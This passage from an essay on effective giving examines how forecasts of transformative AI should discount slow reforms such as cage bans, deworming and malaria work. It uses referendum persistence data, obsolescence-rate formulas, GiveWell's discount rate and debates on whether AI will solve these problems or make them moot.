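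Campaigning for something new may matter even more than these figures suggest. They describe the effect of passing a measure that is already on the ballot, and supporters of a failed measure often try again. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign on an issue nobody else would have raised has an effect of around 60 percentage points on later policy.

These outcomes most likely persist because people stop paying attention. Interest in a subject peaks around the vote and then falls, so few politicians bother to repeal a law that passed or revive one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters came to like a policy because they had lived with it. The results hardly varied with the topic, the political side or the size of the measure, but measures that drew a lot of news coverage or directly affected many people persisted less than obscure ones. That is encouraging for the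 hen campaigner, since few voters think about hen housing.

Close elections to American legislatures have lasting effects too, according to LSE Blogs' *Elections have big consequences that last for decades*. Voters often keep re-electing the narrow winner, who votes in much the same way throughout their career.

### Where the study is weaker

The method works best for close votes. According to *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), a study of school spending and house prices, the effects of close referendums may not hold in places where one side won easily. Freitas-Groff used a simulation to check whether this applies to persistence. For measures with more than 55% support, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually.

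Some kinds of policy probably don't last as long as referendum results. Freitas-Groff found that failed bills in the US Congress often came back later in a weaker form, and that taxes showed a similar pattern. Losing the first vote matters less when the two sides can bargain over the size of a policy. Governments also replace some policies without repealing anything. A speaker in a discussion published by the Bennett School (2023), a public policy institute at Cambridge, complained that Britain had gone through an enormous number of industrial strategies in a few decades.

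The study does not cover corporate commitments, which is its largest gap for animal campaigners. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies don't last as long as laws, but is very unsure. A company can drop a promise without a vote, although it has less reason to if it has already rebuilt its barns.

The study also measures whether a policy, or some version of it, is in force, not how much good it is doing. A cage ban would count as persistent even if inspectors had stopped visiting farms or people had stopped eating eggs.

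The paper dates from 2023, when Freitas-Groff was using it to apply for academic jobs. Economists usually submit such papers to journals only after they find a job, but no journal version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### How much of the value comes late

These results can be used to estimate how much of a law's benefits an early transformation by AI would remove. If a narrow win makes a law at least 40 percentage points more likely to be in force in every year of its first century, it adds an average of at least 40 years in force over that century. If AI ends the benefits ten years after the law takes effect, the win can have added at most ten years by then, and at least 36 more (40% of the remaining 90) would have come later. If each year is worth the same, the transformation removes more than three-quarters of the century's benefits.

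A donor who had assumed that laws add only five years would have expected to lose nothing in this case. Learning how long laws last makes a reform look much more valuable, but nearly all of the extra value lies in the years that AI puts at risk. If the donor is sure that AI will arrive in ten years and end the law's benefits, the discovery adds five years at most. It adds much more for a donor who thinks that AI may come late or that the law would survive it. (Most people are unsure of the date, and need a discounting formula to average over the possibilities.)

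How long a reform lasts can also affect whether it is better than another. West, who co-wrote the shallow review of AI and animal welfare, gave an example in a comment on *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* One project saves four animals a year indefinitely, and another saves five a year but stops after ten years. If farming becomes irrelevant in 20 years, the first project saves more animals, 80 compared with 50. If it becomes irrelevant in ten, the second saves more, 50 compared with 40.

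West used this to defend tactics that only delay the construction of a farm. Another commenter replied that a five-year delay prevents five years of farming whether the industry has ten years left or twenty. Both were right, as they eventually agreed. A short timeline does not make the delay more valuable, but it removes much of the advantage that slower, more lasting projects had.

Rapid AI progress most threatens plans in which each victory prepares for the next. *The Tsunami is Coming* describes a 40-year roadmap to animal liberation that the activist group Direct Action Everywhere published in 2015, with a milestone every five years until 2055. If AI transformed society in 2033, the plan would be less than halfway through, and its early victories would have achieved little of what their supporters wanted from them.

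### Whether laws would last through an AI transformation

Freitas-Groff's estimates come from a period when legislatures, courts and voters kept working in much the same way. Transformative AI could change all three, and the estimates may then no longer hold.

But the oldest laws in the study also went through upheaval after 1900, including two world wars, the Great Depression, and the arrival of cars, television and computers. If technical change is the reason laws don't last, a century of it in ten years might reduce a law's chance of still being in force as much as 100 years normally would. Even so, proposals in the study that narrowly passed were about twice as likely to be in force after 100 years as those that narrowly failed. If the reason is instead elections and shifts in public attention, which AI may not speed up, ten years of rapid technical change would reduce a law's chance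 of survival only about as much as ten ordinary years.

This comparison offers more reassurance that a law will stay in force than that it will keep serving its purpose. Freitas-Groff suggested that because laws are so hard to dislodge politically, technology may be more likely than politics to make them stop mattering, and mentioned that transformative AI could upend everything while a law remained in force. (The economist now investigates AI grants for the funder Longview, according to its *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff*.) *The future will be weirder than that* goes further, arguing that there is no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. If so, a cage ban might remain law for another century even though farms no longer used cages.

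The Depression is a useful test because it changed government. When it began, American local governments got about two-thirds of their own tax revenue from property tax. Coen-Pirani and Wooley use this reliance to explain why state governments grew so much in the 1930s. Goodman counts 17 states that adopted an income tax under budget pressure in the decade beginning in 1930.

 

An upheaval on that scale can end old arrangements, but it can also open a *policy window*, a short period in which a previously blocked reform can pass. Oregon voters rejected an income tax twice in the 1920s, but it passed in 1930 and lasted. Some of the most durable reforms of an AI transformation might likewise pass while it is under way, which gives campaigners a reason to have proposals ready.

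Inattention seems to protect old laws, and AI could also change that. If AI makes lobbying and drafting cheap, an egg producers' association could afford to challenge a cage ban every year instead of once in a generation. But legislators facing mass unemployment or a new kind of weapon might have even less time to reconsider the ban, and leave it in place. Nobody has evidence yet on which effect would be stronger. The referendum study gives some reason to think that if legislatures, courts and egg farms all survive the changes AI brings, a ban passed beforehand will probably still be in force.

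## Discounting a reform for the chance that AI makes it obsolete

A donor who is unsure when AI will end a law's benefits has to count each future year of those benefits at only part of its full value. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a benefit's value for each year people must wait for it.

One reason economists discount future benefits is that people will probably be richer later and need extra money less. For a donor worried about AI, the reason is that these benefits may never come. The *obsolescence rate* is the yearly probability that some change, such as transformative AI, ends a reform's benefits.

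### From a timeline to a yearly rate

We assume for now that the obsolescence rate, h, is the same every year. A reform that is useful at the start of a year then has a 1 − h chance of still being useful at the end. Its chance of staying useful for two years is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and for t years it is (1 − h)^t. The donor multiplies a benefit due in year t by (1 − h)^t to find its expected value.

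People usually summarise an AI timeline by its median, the date by which they see an even chance of transformative AI. If that date is N years away, and AI ends the reform's benefits as soon as it arrives, the reform has an even chance of getting through N years. So

(1 − h)^N = 1/2, which gives h = 1 − 2^(−1/N).

A median 20 years away gives an obsolescence rate of 3.4%. Ten years gives 6.7%, and five years gives 12.9%.

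The median works like the half-life of a radioactive material. If it is ten years, a benefit due in ten years keeps half its value, one due in 20 years a quarter, and one due in 30 years an eighth. The value never reaches zero, because a constant rate always leaves some chance that AI has not arrived yet.

The AI safety leaders' median answer was 2033. For a hen campaigner who starts in January 2027, that is about seven years away, which gives an obsolescence rate of 9.4% a year. At that rate, the benefit of having hens out of cages in 2035, the campaign's ninth year, would count for 41% of its full value, and the benefit in each later year would count for less.

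### A slow reform against a fast one

Suppose the cage ban does one unit of good a year for 30 years, from year 9 to year 38. The campaigner could instead spend the same effort on getting stunning machines into slaughter plants. That work would do three units of good a year in years 1 to 3 and none after that, because the plants would have bought the machines by then anyway. The numbers are invented, but the gap in timing is realistic.

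| Median arrival of transformative AI | Obsolescence rate | Value of the cage ban | Value of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no discount) | 0% | 30 | 9 |
| 20 years away | 3.4% | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| 10 years away | 6.7% | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 years away | 12.9% | 2.2 | 6.9 |

Without a discount, the ban is more than three times as good as the machines, but with a median timeline of five years it is less than a third as good. The ranking flips at a median of about 11 years, or a discount rate of about 6%. Almost all of the change comes from the ban losing value, since even the shortest timeline in the table reduces the machines' value by less than a quarter.

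If the machines did two units of good a year instead of three, the flip would come at about eight years rather than 11. A donor therefore needs to know roughly how much good each project does as well as how soon AI is coming. For animal campaigns, the amount of good is often as hard to estimate as the timing of AI.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of improving a slow reform. For a donor with a median of ten years, the ban is worth 7.0 units. Cutting five years from its lead time, so that its 30 years of benefits began in year 4, would raise its value to 9.9, more than that of the machines. Making the benefits last a century instead would raise it only to 8.0. Freitas-Groff finds that laws won in close referendums often last that long. That durability adds about one unit for this donor, compared with about seven for a donor with a median of 20 years.

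### Dividing a budget between the two

A funder with a large budget can pay for both fast and slow projects, and only has to decide how to split the money between them. Cook (2022) models this decision in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. ("Neartermists" here means people who work on or give to global health or animal welfare.) Cook's fast interventions include pain relief, and paying people to eat fewer animal products if they return to their old diet afterwards. The slow ones include education that raises someone's later earnings, and animal welfare laws.

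Cook thinks most of the best projects in these fields are slow. But funders chose them for their benefits over many years, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same projects also did the most good in their first year. Some fast projects probably do more good in that time. If a funder knew that AGI was a year away and would end the slow projects' effects, all the money should go to the fast ones.

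In the model, the funder has money that earns interest and decides each year how much to spend on fast and slow projects, both of which have diminishing returns. Fast projects produce benefits only in the year the money is spent, while slow projects add to a stock of reforms that produces benefits every year but gradually wears away. The model weights each year's benefits by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, applies a further discount for other dangers, and finds the spending plan with the highest total.

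In both of Cook's examples, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run, before discounting for AI and other factors. The money grows by 5% a year and the discount for other dangers is 3%. In the first example, there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. In the second, those dates are 2030 and 2040. Counting from 2022, the medians correspond to annual obsolescence rates of about 3.8% and 8.3%. The funder spends more on fast projects in the second example. Some of the spending on fast projects is unrelated to AI, because the funder has already funded the best slow projects and the next ones are worse.

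The examples also include a 50% chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends all its remaining money on fast projects. This makes unspent money, which the funder can still redirect, more useful than money already spent on a slow reform. Cook suggests that funders prepare to spend quickly before any warning comes. For example, a charity that has never installed a stunning machine may not be able to install thousands in a year, however much money it receives.

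Cook warns that the model is sensitive to its inputs and meant for illustration, and only weakly recommends that funders include AGI timelines in their estimates for slow projects, spend somewhat faster overall, and consider more fast projects. The model supports these directions better than it supports any particular budget split. It assumes, for example, that opportunities to do good stay the same over time, but a funder who suddenly wanted only fast projects might soon run out of good ones.

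### Deworming and GiveWell's 4%

GiveWell used a discount rate long before anyone asked it to consider AI timelines. GiveWell (2020) explains in an internal document that it discounts future gains in income by 4% a year, the sum of three parts. The first, 1.7 percentage points, accounts for rising incomes, which will make the same gain matter less to people. Another 0.9 points are for benefits such as better nutrition and lower stress, which compound if they start early. The remaining 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a major economic change, a catastrophe or political instability will prevent the expected benefits.

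James Snowden, a GiveWell researcher, chose the 1.4 points by judgment. Even if all 1.4 points had been for AI, they would correspond to a median of about 49 years before AI makes a reform obsolete. Another researcher, Caitlin McGugan, preferred an overall rate of 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, from October 2022, objected that AI researchers' forecasts implied a much higher figure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for detailed AI forecasts, had recently put the median arrival date at 2040, 18 years away, which implied a 3.8% chance each year. A survey of 738 experts had a median of 2059, which implied 1.9%. The post assumed that GiveWell had meant most of its 1.4 points for other dangers, so it added about three points for Cotra's timeline and one for the survey's, raising the overall discount rate to 7% and 5% respectively. The deworming charities'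 estimated cost-effectiveness fell by 45–46% at the 7% rate and by 19% at the 5% rate.

Adding three percentage points to the discount rate matters this much because most of deworming's benefit comes late. If treated children start to earn more eight years later and continue to for 40 years, raising the rate from 4% to 7% cuts the value of those extra earnings by about 45%. The AI timelines of 2022 also look long now. If a donor keeps GiveWell's 4% for everything else and adds 9.4% for AI, the rate implied by a median timeline of 2033, deworming is worth only about a sixth of what it is at 4% alone.

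A loss of 45% could decide whether a programme gets money. GiveWell (2026) funds programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to people in poverty. A programme at ten times the benchmark would fall to 5.5 times, below that threshold, if all its benefits were future earnings like those from deworming. One that mostly prevents deaths would lose far less. When a reader asked about a 10% rate, GiveWell replied that this rate would lower the part of each top charity's estimate that comes from later earnings, but that it did not expect its overall recommendations of those charities to change.

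Others have since reviewed the 4%, and most wanted only small changes. Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, recommended 4.8% overall, which would lower deworming's cost-effectiveness by about 15%. Joshi put the chance of catastrophe at 2.3% a year, but called this a best estimate that could easily change. GiveWell then paid the research group Rethink Priorities for a review. Kudymowa and Hu's *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) recommended 4.3%, because it used a higher forecast of economic growth and made a small correction to GiveWell's formula. It tentatively kept the 1.4 points for upheavals.

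Kudymowa and Hu spent little time on that part and had low confidence in it. They kept it partly because it roughly matched other organisations' figures. But many of those figures cover only death, extinction or catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, for instance, allowed 0.225% a year for extinction when it looked more than 25 years ahead. Such figures leave out an AI boom that makes everyone in Kenya rich, which could also make the extra earnings from deworming nearly worthless. Matching them is therefore weak evidence that 1.4 points are enough for AI.

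In January 2026 the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the review. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) argues that the difference between 4.0% and 4.3% is not worth worrying about, because the right rate probably varies by at least that much between regions. This is a fair criticism when the difference is 0.3 percentage points, but short AI timelines would add nine or more points to the rate.

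Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, also point out that comparing GiveWell's 4% discount rate with another organisation's can be misleading. GiveWell applies its rate to gains in the logarithm of income, so it roughly counts percentage gains. A fixed gain of $100 a year is a smaller percentage of a larger income, so if incomes grow by about 3% a year, that $100 is discounted at more than 7% a year. This rate has nothing to do with AI, and adding the three percentage points from the 2022 critique would take it above 10%.

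By July 2026, Coefficient Giving, one of GiveWell's funders, was inviting research on how cost-effectiveness analyses should change if AI transforms the world. Its *Request for Proposals* offered grants of under $100,000 and mentioned, as one possibility, a large change in how much health counts relative to income. GiveWell updated its account of its cost-effectiveness method in September 2026 but announced no new discount rate.

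### Promises to hens in Poland

Discounting can change an animal campaign's estimated value even more. A cost-effectiveness analysis of Anima International's campaigns in Poland included a curve for the chance that companies' animal welfare promises would still be relevant in each future year. The curve was based partly on a forecast that the world would slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as today, and about 12% as many in 2122. Under this curve, the promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years.

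In their shallow review of AI and animal welfare, Vaintrob and West redrew the curve to allow for AI and got a median of nine years until obsolescence. Assuming a constant rate, this raises the annual chance of obsolescence from about 1.9% to 7.4%. They called the new curve oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it. They were more confident that animal welfare groups should apply some discount of this kind, but were unsure how much it would change what the groups did.

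They also suggested a cruder rule of ignoring anything that happens more than ten years from now. In the example of the cage ban and the machines, this leaves the ban with two units (years 9 and 10) and the machines with all nine. The rule is easy to apply, but it gives year 10 full weight and year 11 none, whereas the formula, with a median of ten years, gives them 50% and 47%.

A cut-off can also reduce the estimated value of projects that most people would call fast. One commenter on the review estimated that a donation takes about 19 months to produce a working shrimp stunner, including six to eight months for delivery and installation, and that the stunner then provides ten years of benefit. A ten-year cut-off would leave 84% of that benefit, while a five-year cut-off would leave only 34%.

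Rethink Priorities (2026) uses another method in its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. For a donor who sees an X% chance of an AI catastrophe soon, the fund's model takes X% off the score of everything except work on AI risk. The organisation chose a default of 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. It would like to improve this figure with formal surveys. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the fund has already given out more than $700,000 on this basis in its first round.

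A flat discount makes other causes look worse relative to AI, but it doesn't help a donor choose between slow and fast projects. Taking 40% off both the cage ban and the machines leaves 18 units for the ban and 5.4 for the machines, so the ban is still more than three times as good. The fund's AI discount is the same for a machine that starts work next month and a law that starts in 2035. The fund's model also has separate weights for different periods, such as 5–10 and 10–20 years from now, which could serve the same purpose as the obsolescence rate.

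### When one constant rate is misleading

Two donors can agree on the median arrival date for transformative AI and still value the cage ban and the machines very differently. One might be sure that transformative AI can't arrive within five years, but give it a 12.9% chance in each year after that. The median is then ten years away, and the ban is worth 4.4 units and the machines 9. The other might give AI a 6.7% chance in each of the next ten years, and think that if it hasn't arrived by then, progress will have stalled for decades. The median is again ten years away, but the ban is worth 15 units and the machines 7.8. With a constant rate, the ban was worth 7.0 units and the machines 7.8.

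The author of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, who posts as OscarD, acknowledged this problem. The post called its own method naive and suggested dropping the constant rate altogether, and instead tracking the chance that no major change has happened by each year. This is little extra work in a spreadsheet. (Someone torn between several timelines should also average the values they produce and not the rates.)

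The formula also assumes that AI ends a reform's benefits on the day it arrives. That could be far too early if Narayanan is right that organisations take decades to rebuild themselves around AI. If the median time until AI arrives is ten years, and AI takes another ten to affect egg farms, the value of the cage ban rises from 7.0 to about 14 units. The value of the machines rises only to 9, so the ban is again worth more.

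OscarD accepted that a delay of this kind in the poorest countries would weaken the case against GiveWell's rate, and explained that the post concerned a world that moved quickly to collapse or to economic growth of at least 20% a year. One commenter thought a long delay unlikely unless certain scientific problems proved very hard. But Coefficient Giving expects that AI might speed up the discovery of treatments far more than it speeds up clinical trials, approval and manufacturing, and that getting new treatments to the poor could become the main obstacle. Children in countries with few clinics might then still need today's health programmes for some time after laboratories have found something better.

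Even a small chance that a reform survives AI can greatly affect its value. If the median time until AI arrives is ten years, the ban needs only a 4% chance of keeping all its benefits afterward to match the machines, assuming the machines have the same chance. If the median is five years, it needs about 18%. The ban gains so much because nearly all of its 30 units come late. Rounding a small chance of survival down to zero may therefore be the most important assumption in a donor's calculation.

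Saving a life is different, because a child who survives malaria may live to benefit from AI. One reply to the GiveWell critique proposed discounting life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. OscarD added that if technology might greatly extend life, someone alive today could have an expected lifespan of over 100 years.

If GiveWell changed its discount rate to account for AI, it would need one rate for income, which a boom could make less valuable, and a lower one for survival. In 2020 it did not discount the benefit of preventing deaths. By 2023, according to Kudymowa and Hu, it was discounting health benefits, but only by the 1.4 points for upheavals. If it raised that figure to match AI timelines, it would leave out much of the value of a saved child's later life, even in futures where AI made that life longer and better.

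Bednets also avoid most of the discount because they work quickly. GiveWell's *Estimating Equivalent Coverage Years for Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2020) explains that campaigns usually hand out nets every 36 months, but that the nets wear out and on average give less than three years of full protection. Three equal years of protection starting now would keep 87% of their value if the median time until AI makes the nets obsolete is ten years, and 76% if it is five. The actual loss would be smaller because nets provide most of their benefit in the early years, before they wear out. A donor who switches from deworming to bednets therefore avoids most of the discount while still funding global health.

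Some slow projects are good enough to be worth the risk that AI makes them obsolete. For example, a research programme on the welfare of wild animals might take 15 years to pay off but do five times as much good as a project that pays off immediately. If the median time until AI makes the programme obsolete is ten years, it keeps 35% of its value, so it is still about 1.8 times as good as the alternative. It is the worse choice only if the median is less than about six and a half years.

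Funding can also run out within 15 years, and governments can lose interest in the environment. If such risks add up to 3% a year, the programme has to be about 4.5 times as good as the immediate project to be worth choosing, compared with 2.8 times when AI is the only risk considered. A programme that is five times as good is still worth choosing, but only by a small margin.

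## Whether AI will solve other problems, make them moot or change them

To discount a reform, a donor needs only a date for AI's arrival and the chance that the reform still does good afterwards. Even a small chance can change which of two projects looks better, and to estimate it the donor has to ask what AI would do to the problem itself, such as malaria or the welfare of hens.

In July 2025, Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined three reasons for thinking that the chance is close to zero. Aligned AI, which pursues the goals people meant it to have, might solve the problem. Misaligned AI, which pursues other goals, might kill everyone, so that the problem no longer matters. Or AI might change the world so much that campaigners would do better to save their effort until they can see what it looks like. The researchers had heard these doubts from potential funders and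 from people who had begun to question their own projects.

They set out to refute an extreme view, that AI makes other work useless or nearly so. One reader replied that a milder view, on which other causes lose 50–90% of their value, would be harder to refute and could still justify moving a lot of money. The researchers agreed that AI can take large chunks out of a project's value. They would not accept a standard percentage, though, because AI makes some projects worth more. (None of this settles whether work on AI would be worth more still.)

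### Problems that aligned AI might solve

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs Anthropic and used to do research in biology, describes what aligned AI might do for medicine. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei guesses that about one big discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. If biology is mainly short of people who notice such things, AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. Amodei expects the results to include reliable prevention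 and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases.

If AI later finds better malaria drugs than chemists do, paying chemists to search now would help only until then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for drug discovery but not for most of the other challenges it discusses.

Clatterbuck and her co-author don't deny that AI may be a brilliant inventor. They want to know how it would solve problems that have already resisted plenty of intelligent people. Someone has to turn an invention into a reliable product and get it to those who need it, and may run short of energy, equipment, data or money on the way. The law can also block a good solution. Aligned AI would presumably obey the law, so somebody would still have to campaign to change it. The researchers add that "AI will solve it" applies just as well to AI safety, and that anyone who drops malaria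 for this reason should explain why AI won't also take care of AI. (There is a fair answer to this. People can't safely leave a problem to AI until they have aligned it.)

Amodei concedes much of this. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists limits on it, including slow experiments, missing data and people's unwillingness to change their habits. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, and says this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. A donor who believes Amodei therefore has a reason to stop funding drug searches but keep funding the clinics and supply chains that would deliver whatever AI discovers.

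Inventions might also avoid some human obstacles. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. Amodei points out that a single-dose vaccine would be much easier to distribute, and that genetically modifying mosquitoes to wipe them out might take only one or a few central actions. Governments would still have to allow the release of the modified mosquitoes, so this approach would replace thousands of small practical problems with one large political problem, which may or may not be easier to solve.

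### Testing whether AI can solve a problem

The Rethink Priorities researchers suggest judging each project separately, starting with what it needs to succeed, such as an invention, an affordable price, legal permission or a change in what people want. The more of these a project needs, and the less they depend on each other, the less likely AI is to deliver them all. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of providing the invention, a 90% chance of making it affordable, a 50% chance of changing the law and a 50% chance of changing the culture. If these chances are independent, AI has about a 20% chance of solving the whole problem.

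The donor then asks how good AI is at each part. The researchers are most confident about invention, expect some help with costs, and are much less sure about politics and culture. They also ask whether AI helps the other side. A campaigner who writes better leaflets with AI gains little if the opposing lobby does too. Timing also matters, because a project that produces results in six months may be over before AI can affect it.

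AI could help with malaria drugs because the hardest part is inventing them, and no industry profits from keeping malaria alive. The parasite evolves resistance to drugs, but unlike a human opponent, it can't use AI to do so. Health Policy Watch's *Global Malaria Threat Deepens as Drug Resistance Rises* describes one promising new medicine, GanLum, a drug combination from Novartis and its partners that works about as well as the current standard treatment and may also kill resistant parasites.

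AI is less likely to solve malaria as a whole. The same article puts world spending on malaria in 2024 at about $3.9 billion, less than half of what the global strategy calls for. There were about 282 million cases that year, nine million more than the year before, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). *Can We Win the Malaria Arms Race?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that funding is collapsing while resistance spreads across Africa. About 95% of malaria deaths occur in the African region, and most are among children under five, according to the World Health Organization. AI could find a better drug next year without changing who pays for it. If the drug were much cheaper, existing budgets would go further, but health workers would still have to reach the same villages.

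### Factory farming

Animal advocates who hope that AI will end factory farming usually have cultivated meat in mind. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) examined the obstacles to it one by one. They assumed that nobody would build AGI or transformative AI in the next five years, so their conclusions describe what less advanced AI could do.

| Obstacle | Is AI already helping? | Could AI help within five years? |
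|---|---|---|
| Designing cells and the liquid that feeds them | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work at large scale | Partially | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partially | Partially |
| Making the factories cheaper | No | Unclear, leaning no |
| Getting through regulation | Partially | Partially |
| Political bans | No | Leaning no |
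| Consumer acceptance | No | Unclear |
| Attracting funding | No | Unclear, leaning no |

Moulange and McAuliffe based these judgments on published work, a conference and interviews with five experts and researchers. The judgments fit the general pattern that AI helps most in the laboratory and least with politicians and shoppers. Even in the laboratory, AI can't learn from data that companies keep secret, and Moulange and McAuliffe regard the lack of open data as the main constraint.

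Conventional meat producers can use AI too, and they have more data and money to use it with. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* expects the same of most advocacy tools, because the meat industry can buy them too. It mentions new companies as a possible exception because they might adopt AI faster than an industry with large, inflexible buildings.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* takes the same point further, arguing that by the time robots and a better understanding of biology have made cultivated meat cheap, they will have made animal meat cheap too. Cultivated meat might be cheaper for expensive cuts of beef, since cattle use a lot of feed on things nobody eats. Shrimp waste so little feed that cultivated shrimp may never be cheaper. But if people were very rich and a year's supply of meat cost $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, they would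 buy whichever they preferred. The post says that only 13% of consumers today would prefer cultivated meat. It gives an 80% chance that transformative AI makes the technology possible and, if so, a 40% chance (a figure it calls "very vibesy") that cultivated meat or something similar makes up most of the meat supply, or 32% overall.

The Rethink Priorities researchers had made a different argument, that building enough factories would probably take years even after AI found a cheap process. A reader thought two years might be enough, because AI could go straight to an efficient process without decades of small improvements, investors who had grown rich from AI could pay for the plants, and builders could put up many at once. The researchers largely agreed that factory capacity was not the main difficulty and pointed to social and legal barriers instead.

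Those barriers could disappear too. The researchers acknowledged that people might change their habits quickly if alternatives became far cheaper than meat from animals. A society made rich by AI could also afford to treat farmed animals much better. The post about factory farms describes this as plausible, but notes that farms already neglect improvements that would cost almost nothing. Factory farming looks much harder for AI to solve than drug discovery, mainly because success depends on what people want to eat and what they let others sell.

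### Catastrophe and the all-or-nothing view

A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would end the work of every charity. Someone who thinks this is the most likely outcome can reasonably conclude that preventing it is the best way to help hens or children with malaria.

Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that a global nuclear war would also wipe out most of what charities achieve, yet hardly anyone wants malaria charities to close until that danger has passed. AI may well be the greater danger, but the donor needs to say how much greater. Benefits due after the point when AI might kill everyone keep 90% of their value if the chance of that happening is 10%, and 10% if the chance is 90%. Benefits that arrive earlier keep their full value, so even a very pessimistic donor could fund bednets for next year.

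Some catastrophes would also leave survivors. A dictator with powerful AI might rule for a very long time, or factory farming might expand enormously. Work on democracy or on people's concern for animals would matter more in these cases if it made such futures less likely or less cruel.

One argument for working only on alignment is that if AI goes well, it will solve every other problem, and if it goes badly, no other problem will matter. The Rethink Priorities researchers object that this treats AI as a single event with two possible outcomes. They compare it with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, nuclear weapons would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter.

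The comparison is limited, because a bomb can't do research or run a company. But even if AI is far more powerful than any bomb, the two-outcome argument is incomplete, because AI could be perfectly aligned with people who like cheap chicken and help them produce more of it.

### Whether to wait

Some advocates think AI will change so much that they should save their money and energy for afterwards. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* applies this idea to animal advocacy. It expects AI to produce a technical plan for making clean (cultivated) meat within about 15 years. This would not end factory farming, but each dollar would achieve much more than it does now. The post therefore recommends investing money, doing research and building the movement, while spending less on immediate campaigns. It makes exceptions for barriers that advocates can start removing now, such as legal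 bans and the difficulty of certifying cultivated meat as halal at scale.

A simple calculation can make waiting to spend money look very attractive. Suppose a fund grows by 7% a year, roughly doubling in ten years, and each dollar then does five times as much good as it would today. Waiting would achieve about ten times as much as spending now, so it would be the better choice even if the fund had only a one-in-eight chance of still being able to spend the money usefully.

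The weak point is the assumption that each dollar will do five times as much good. One commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* argued that if people become far richer, good meat substitutes and better treatment of animals will cost almost nothing. Money saved for ten years would then pay for changes that were about to happen anyway. The commenter expected the same wealth but drew the opposite conclusion, favouring projects with large benefits in the next ten years or so.

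A movement that waits can also lose things that money can't quickly replace. Clatterbuck and her co-author warn that experienced people leave when work in a field stops, and that nobody may be left to give advice once AI has transformed the world. They also doubt that everything will change. What makes a chicken suffer will probably be much the same, so research on it should stay useful. People nearly always know more later, so a general rule of waiting for better information would mean never acting.

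They also reply, less convincingly, that if AI is as likely to help a cause as to hinder it, the two possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best option. This works only if the possible gains are as large as the possible losses. If there is an even chance that AI makes a cage ban worthless, there would have to be an equal chance that AI doubles the ban's value, and it is hard to see how that would happen.

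### Plans for a world too strange to predict

In their shallow review, Vaintrob and West discuss a promise by McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs. After AI has transformed the economy, there may be no McDonald's, and perhaps no cages or eggs either. They therefore count the promise's benefits after that transformation as roughly zero, unless campaigners have a specific reason to think it would last.

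A commenter thought this went too far and described six possible versions of 2050. In three, the promise is useless because there are no physical humans, people eat quite different food, or they no longer want McDonald's. In the others, McDonald's survives a radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or nobody builds AGI. The commenter saw no clear reason to think the first three more likely than the others.

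West replied that even normal-looking futures are probably weirder than people imagine. Companies already use a rise of around 40% in egg prices as an excuse to drop their promises, and a revolution in the world economy would give them a stronger one. If AI could run McDonald's without any staff, it could probably find a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages, and the new method might be kinder or crueller.

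Another reader gave probabilities for the six versions: 65% for no physical humans (mostly because everyone has died), 15% for quite different food, 15% for no AGI, and very little for the rest. That leaves at most 5% for a world where AGI arrives and McDonald's keeps its promise, or about 6% of the futures with AGI. With a median of ten years, the cage ban needed 4% to match the stunning machines, so 6% would be enough. With a median of five years, it needed about 18%, which is far above this reader's estimate.

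Some of the disagreement comes from people picturing different futures. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. One commenter replied that few people in AI safety assume this. The people the commenter talks to are more likely to expect that, even if things go well, biological humans will survive but not be a major force in the world, like the Amish today. The post quotes Matt Reardon, who is confident that AI will end factory farming and thinks that only a "pathological obsession" with tradition could take it into space. Both sides could be right, since a civilisation of robots, which would not need meat, could spread through the galaxy while people on Earth keep eating much as they do now.

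The 2026 essay on why today's politics would have no force after AGI also criticises other animal advocates for treating AGI as a tool for speeding up research. These advocates want to train campaigners and policy experts for when cultivated meat becomes cheap, but the essay argues that by then AGI would be better at both jobs.

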